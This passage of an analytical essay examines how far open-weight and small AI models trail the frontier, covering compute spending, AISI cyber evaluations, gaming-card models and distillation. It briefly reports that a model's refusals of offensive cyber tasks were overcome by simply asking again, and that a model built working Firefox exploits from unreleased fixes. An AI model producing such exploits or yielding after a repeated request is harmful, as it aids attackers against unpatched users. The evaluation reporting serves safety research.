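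The companies that operate the largest cloud data centres have increased their investment more slowly. Their capital expenditure quadrupled between GPT-4's release and mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), or about 1.5-fold a year. A dollar also buys almost 1.5 times as much computing performance each year, so the computing power they can buy has grown a little more than twofold a year. This figure is a rough guide because capital expenditure covers buildings and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI chips.

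These sums cover not only training runs but also serving customers and, above all, experiments, which Epoch AI thinks take up most of the compute that developers use for research. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, spending grows 33-fold in four years, and a developer on a fixed budget falls behind by the same factor. This gap is about half the 64-fold gap in the earlier projection, but far above the fourfold gap that would follow if large investors doubled their spending only every two years.

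Total compute budgets also differ widely. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Zhipu is one of the twelve companies that had trained a model at GPT-4's scale, so a developer can reach that scale and still be far behind the leaders. Ho found that the gap in training compute between Chinese and American models had grown, though not dramatically. He guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute has hardly changed.

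Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It could widen, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. Money may also be a constraint, since the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Ho is much less sure about the longer run, because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad or smuggle them, and China's own chip industry may eventually catch up.

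The best test of the leaders' position would be to compare the total compute available to each developer over several years. In September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates of this for five leading laboratories. These estimates would include the compute used for experiments, reinforcement learning and running models, which a count of training FLOP leaves out.

### How soon others can download the same abilities

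A capability stops being scarce once somebody publishes the weights of a model that has it, however large the leaders' clusters become, because people who download the weights don't have to train anything. The time it takes for an open-weight model to match a leading closed one is therefore evidence about whether a capability can be contained, but not evidence that more people can afford frontier training. If Moonshot publishes a model and a million people download it, the number of developers who can train such a model stays the same.

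Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average only three months behind the best models overall from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which it had not been significantly worse than the best model in the world.

Six or seven months seems a fairer description of the lag than four. Scores on the index are uncertain, and for the four-month figure Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. If the open model must actually have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores gives a similar result. Open models were 8 points behind, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which implies a lag of about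 seven months.

Even that figure is probably too low, for two more reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the true frontier may be ahead of the measured one.

Under Pilz and colleagues' framework, with the growth rates used earlier, a company with a hundredth of the leader's budget would wait 3.6 years for a new capability. In practice, the wait for an open-weight model with that capability has usually been less than a year.

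### Cyberattacks

General benchmarks mix harmless abilities with dangerous ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, directly measured one of the dangerous ones, cyber capability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

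The first test consisted of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. They ranged from problems for someone without a background in security to problems that usually require an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

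In the second test, the models had to carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 had, which puts it just under seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier when it was new. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those of the first test because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company.

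Taken together, the tests put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months in AISI's tests of models from most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again.

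The narrowing may not have lasted. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that Britain's AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would soon make the same jump. Later evidence suggests they had not. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and The Decoder reported that it did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the difference between their figures may not reflect a real change.

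A gap of half a year can still be too short for defenders. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that had been published in the browser's source code but not yet delivered to users. The model used the information in those fixes to produce working attacks on six releases. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce. This is a problem for the previous section's proposal that AI developers hold back a model until people have repaired the flaws it can find, because that proposal assumes repairs reach users before attackers can study them.

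AISI says its results allow no conclusions about other dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. Measuring how long an open-weight model takes to match Mythos Preview, on tests the open-weight model's developer has never seen, would settle the question for cyberattacks. For other dangers, somebody would first have to run the same kind of comparison.

### What runs on a gaming card

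Some open-weight models are small enough for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI asked how far the best of these trail the frontier. It assumed that the user compresses each weight to about 4 bits and leaves some memory free for the text in progress. Under these assumptions an RTX 4090 can hold a model of up to about 28 billion parameters, and its successor, the RTX 5090, one of up to about 40 billion. The newer card cost less than $2,500. Epoch then fitted a trend line to the best models of this size and another to the best models of any size, and measured the time between the two lines:

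| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, a rating based on which answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The longest lag is probably the most reliable, because developers of small models often optimise them for particular benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi 4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, far above the 31% of GPT-4's June 2023 version, yet users on LM Arena slightly preferred GPT-4. Judged by LM Arena users' preferences, Google's Gemma 2 27B was the first model in Epoch's data that fitted on one gaming card and beat the old GPT-4. It came out in June 2024, a year after Wiblin and Heim discussed when GPT-4 would run on a home computer.

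In that interview, Heim had pointed to memory as an obstacle. He was right that GPT-4 itself, which reportedly has 1.8 trillion parameters, would not fit on a gaming card. But a model about one sixty-seventh of that size later pleased users just as well, and people could run it at home. Wiblin had asked about training a model rather than running one, but this took less than the ten years he had mentioned.

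Epoch's estimate of what fits on a card is somewhat high. It allows for about 8,000 tokens of text, while reasoning models could average 20,000 tokens per answer by then. That much text would take up 15 GiB of the card's memory instead of 6.6 GiB. On Epoch's other assumptions, an RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters. Methods that save memory reduce speed or quality.

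The result is also more than a year old, and the best open-weight models have since grown. Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Even at 4 bits per weight, it would fill the memory of almost 50 RTX 5090s. A company can rent a server for such a model, and so can a criminal with a stolen credit card, but few people can run it at home. Models that fit on a gaming card may therefore be falling further behind the best open-weight models. Repeating Epoch's study with 2026 models would show whether they are.

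### Why the followers stay so close

Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored about as well with roughly a ninetieth of the estimated training compute. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, but GPT-5 also used about eleven times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be expected to be further behind than this.

Epoch AI's essay by Ho considers three explanations for how developers with few chips might keep up with the leaders. One is that they invent better algorithms because they have to. Ho doubts this, since testing new ideas takes compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Another is that they copy what the leaders have discovered. A small team of academics came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies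 built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. However, the leaders can copy published methods too, and they move further ahead while a follower's next model is still in training.

Ho finds distillation more convincing. Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 47% on GPQA-Diamond. A model of the same size and family scored 62% after DeepSeek trained it on output from its reasoning model R1. About 4 billion tokens of such output can be enough, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Ho guesses that distillation lets a follower use several times less compute, though not ten times less. The smallest distilled models are much weaker than the original. A version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34% on the same test, compared with 71.5% for R1 itself.

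If Ho is right, followers stay close partly because the leaders sell access to their models. A leader that kept its best model to itself, or sold it only to selected customers, would make distillation harder and might lengthen the lag. Chip controls do not restrict access to models in this way.

The lag also depends on what a few companies decide to publish. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta has since moved towards closed ones, and Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. These developers still need large clusters. Kimi K2.5's training computation alone would occupy about 1,700 H100s for a hundred days, and an inspector could probably find a cluster of that size. A government can therefore still use chips to influence who trains the next strong open-weight model, but only before the developer uploads the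 weights.
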